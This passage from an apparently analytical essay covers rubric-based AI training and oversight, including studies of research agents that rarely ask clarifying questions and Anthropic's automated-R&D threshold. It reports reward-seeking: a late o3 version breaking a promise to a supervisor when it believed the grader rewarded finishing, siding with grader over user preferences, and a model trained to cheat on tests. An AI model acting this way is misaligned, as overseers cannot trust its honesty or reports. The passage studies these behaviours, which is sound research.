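The self-rewarding experiment used only HealthBench, where about three-quarters of the rubric weight is for including something. Some of its improvement could therefore be the kind that the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment disliked. When those judges had no rubric, they preferred the original medical model to the one trained with the strong grader, although the trained model kept improving on HealthBench.

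But those judges may be wrong. The researchers had compared them with human experts only on individual criteria, whereas the 78.4% comes from the AI models' overall impressions, which rubrics are supposed to improve on. Doctors might disagree with the judges, even though all three leaned the same way.

High agreement between graders is also weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems. Two graders can agree perfectly that a briefing describes three attacks, just as two resolvers can agree about Q, without either knowing whether the briefing helped the board. Rubrics probably work best where doing the job well mostly means including known things, as in a handover between hospital shifts. They are riskier where the main skill is deciding what to leave out.

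### Asking before answering

An AI system could avoid some mismatches by asking the principal what the request means. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested whether research agents do this. (These are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports.)

To see what people leave out, the team collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers, who had reworded their queries after unsatisfactory answers. In 176 pairs, the final query contained information that the first lacked. The first query lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these pairs, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks and graded the agents' answers by what the full query had asked for.

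The table shows the results for the vaguest queries on one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA.

| Agent | Score with full query | Score with vague query | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

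Across the three benchmarks, the vaguest queries lowered scores by 26% to 65%, and no agent asked for clarification more than 18.1% of the time. For example, one query was about using a drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the share of citations that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly, so a reader who checked only the citations would not have noticed the problem.

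No agent could have guessed some of what the researchers deleted, so those losses are better evidence of the harm of not asking for clarification than of poor research. Some vague queries did no harm, and one answer scored higher after the researchers replaced technical terms in the query with general ones.

Removing preferences had a smaller effect, and Wen, Dong and colleagues advise users to focus on scope and terminology. That advice may partly reflect the scoring. If a rubric mostly checks content, a twenty-page report for engineers could lose few points even if the board wanted one page for non-specialists.

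*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise agents' completion and success rates by about 15 percentage points but do little to stop them violating constraints. But agents can misjudge when to ask and what to ask. In *LHAW* (2026), which tested long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that simply prompting models to ask did not work, because they either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

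Li and colleagues instead trained models with a reward for useful questions, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This reward is similar to the measures of changed belief that researchers use to compare forecasting questions. Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and its decisions on whether to ask were right 84% of the time. In software engineering, a model trained for *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The low rates in Wen, Dong and colleagues' study therefore probably reflect the agents' training more than any limit on what agents can learn.

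In the software engineering study, as in *LHAW*, simulated users answered the questions. A real board may not know the answer, or its members may first have to agree on one.

### Siding with the grader

A model trained on a proxy might also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards helpful behavior, such a model behaves exactly like one that aims to help its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

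The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set showed a model acting on them. Both copies were then given a programming task. They had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

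The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

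In both columns the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version was mostly following the grader. It had already broken the promise at roughly the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the drop to 9% is more informative. That drop suggests the late version was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

In a second experiment, the documents described a grader and users with different preferences on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences instead of the users'. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described differences between users and OpenAI's leaders and did not mention a grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive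 to anything they read. Training that had taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on programming tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The evidence on o3 comes from one training run of an older model, and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main tests, the increase was smaller, and for some pairings it was uncertain. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results, so not finding the effect in another model might only mean that the documents had not worked.

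If the result holds more widely, better rubrics won't always be enough. Adding a criterion for honesty could teach such a model that the grader now rewards honesty, and the model might stop being honest wherever it predicts that the grader rewards something else. The traders who bet on how token holders would vote about Trump's phone call had a similar incentive, because their profits depended on the vote and not on whether the call had taken place.

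### A threshold that counts expectations

Thresholds for supervising AI companies involve the same trade-off between ambiguity and mismatch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. The worry is that AI could speed up its own development so much that other dangers arrive very quickly.

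One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities progressing at twice both the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if capabilities normally grow ninefold a year by some measure, they would have to grow 81-fold in a year. It must also seem plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring even faster acceleration.

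On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

A rule that counted only observed progress would have been slower. Suppose the true rate of progress doubles on 1 January and the rule uses average progress over the previous twelve months. The average is 1.5 times the old rate at the end of June and doesn't reach 2 until the end of December, by which time the company has made two years' progress at the old rate. The delay is longer if the rule counts progress only after new models have been trained and tested. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem on 2 November, when it added to its filing that it had in the past failed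 to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Observed progress is also harder to check than it sounds. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to a private version, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. METR separately estimated a factor of about 2 for October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

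Staff surveys don't necessarily make such evidence more precise. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and how the questions were framed.

Counting expectations makes the rule faster but gives outsiders less to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing doesn't specify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or a date. Outsiders therefore can't judge the expectation now or score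 it later.

Most of this problem arises when the company declares nothing. Because the policy says "observe *or* expect", including "expect" can only bring the threshold forward. A company that declares the threshold met because it expects a doubling accepts the need for precautions sooner than a rule based only on observation would require. But a company could also expect a doubling and not say so, and an outsider who had seen no forecasts could not show that it expected one.

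Anthropic could keep the early warning and make it easier to check by giving an outside evaluator dated forecasts of a specific capability measure. These would be published and scored once they are no longer commercially sensitive. The policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, might be sensible. An observed acceleration of 1.5 could be one such threshold.

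A reader can still mistake this proxy for the danger it stands for. METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A result of "met" is a warning about where research is heading, and it does not mean that current models are already catastrophically dangerous.

### Testing a rubric while training continues

Training changes the model's answers, so developers have to test a rubric repeatedly. The most direct test uses *held-out judgments*, which the principal makes and the developers never use for training. At each stage of training, board members would compare briefings from the original and trained models without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which. This applies the principal's audit of forecasting questions to AI training.

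In an invented example, the rubric score rises from 60% early in training to 85% later. Over the same period, the share of 100 pairs in which the board prefers the trained model's briefing falls from 70% to 45%. Chance alone would produce a fall that large less than one time in a thousand, so the developers should stop training and find out what the rubric is rewarding.

Cheaper signals can't fully replace the board. Mahmoud and colleagues propose having the model write answers given the rubric, then measuring how likely it is to write the same answers without it. Changes in this measure closely followed the frontier models' rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and showed when training against the weak grader had stopped helping. But because the measure follows rubric scores, it could improve while the model neglects a quality that the rubric omits.

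Developers can adapt the split-ballot test by asking somebody who has seen only the board's request to write a second rubric, and keeping that rubric out of training. If the score rises on the first rubric but not on the second, the model has probably learned something specific to the first. If both scores rise, both rubrics may still leave out the same thing.

The held-out judgments can become less reliable with repeated use too. A developer who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one the board likes best has started to optimize for the board's impressions, and needs a fresh set of judgments for the final check. Board members may also prefer a briefing because it is persuasive. A separate test of what they learned would help detect that. For example, a director who has read a useful briefing should be able to work out how much an attack would have to cost to justify buying the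 backups.
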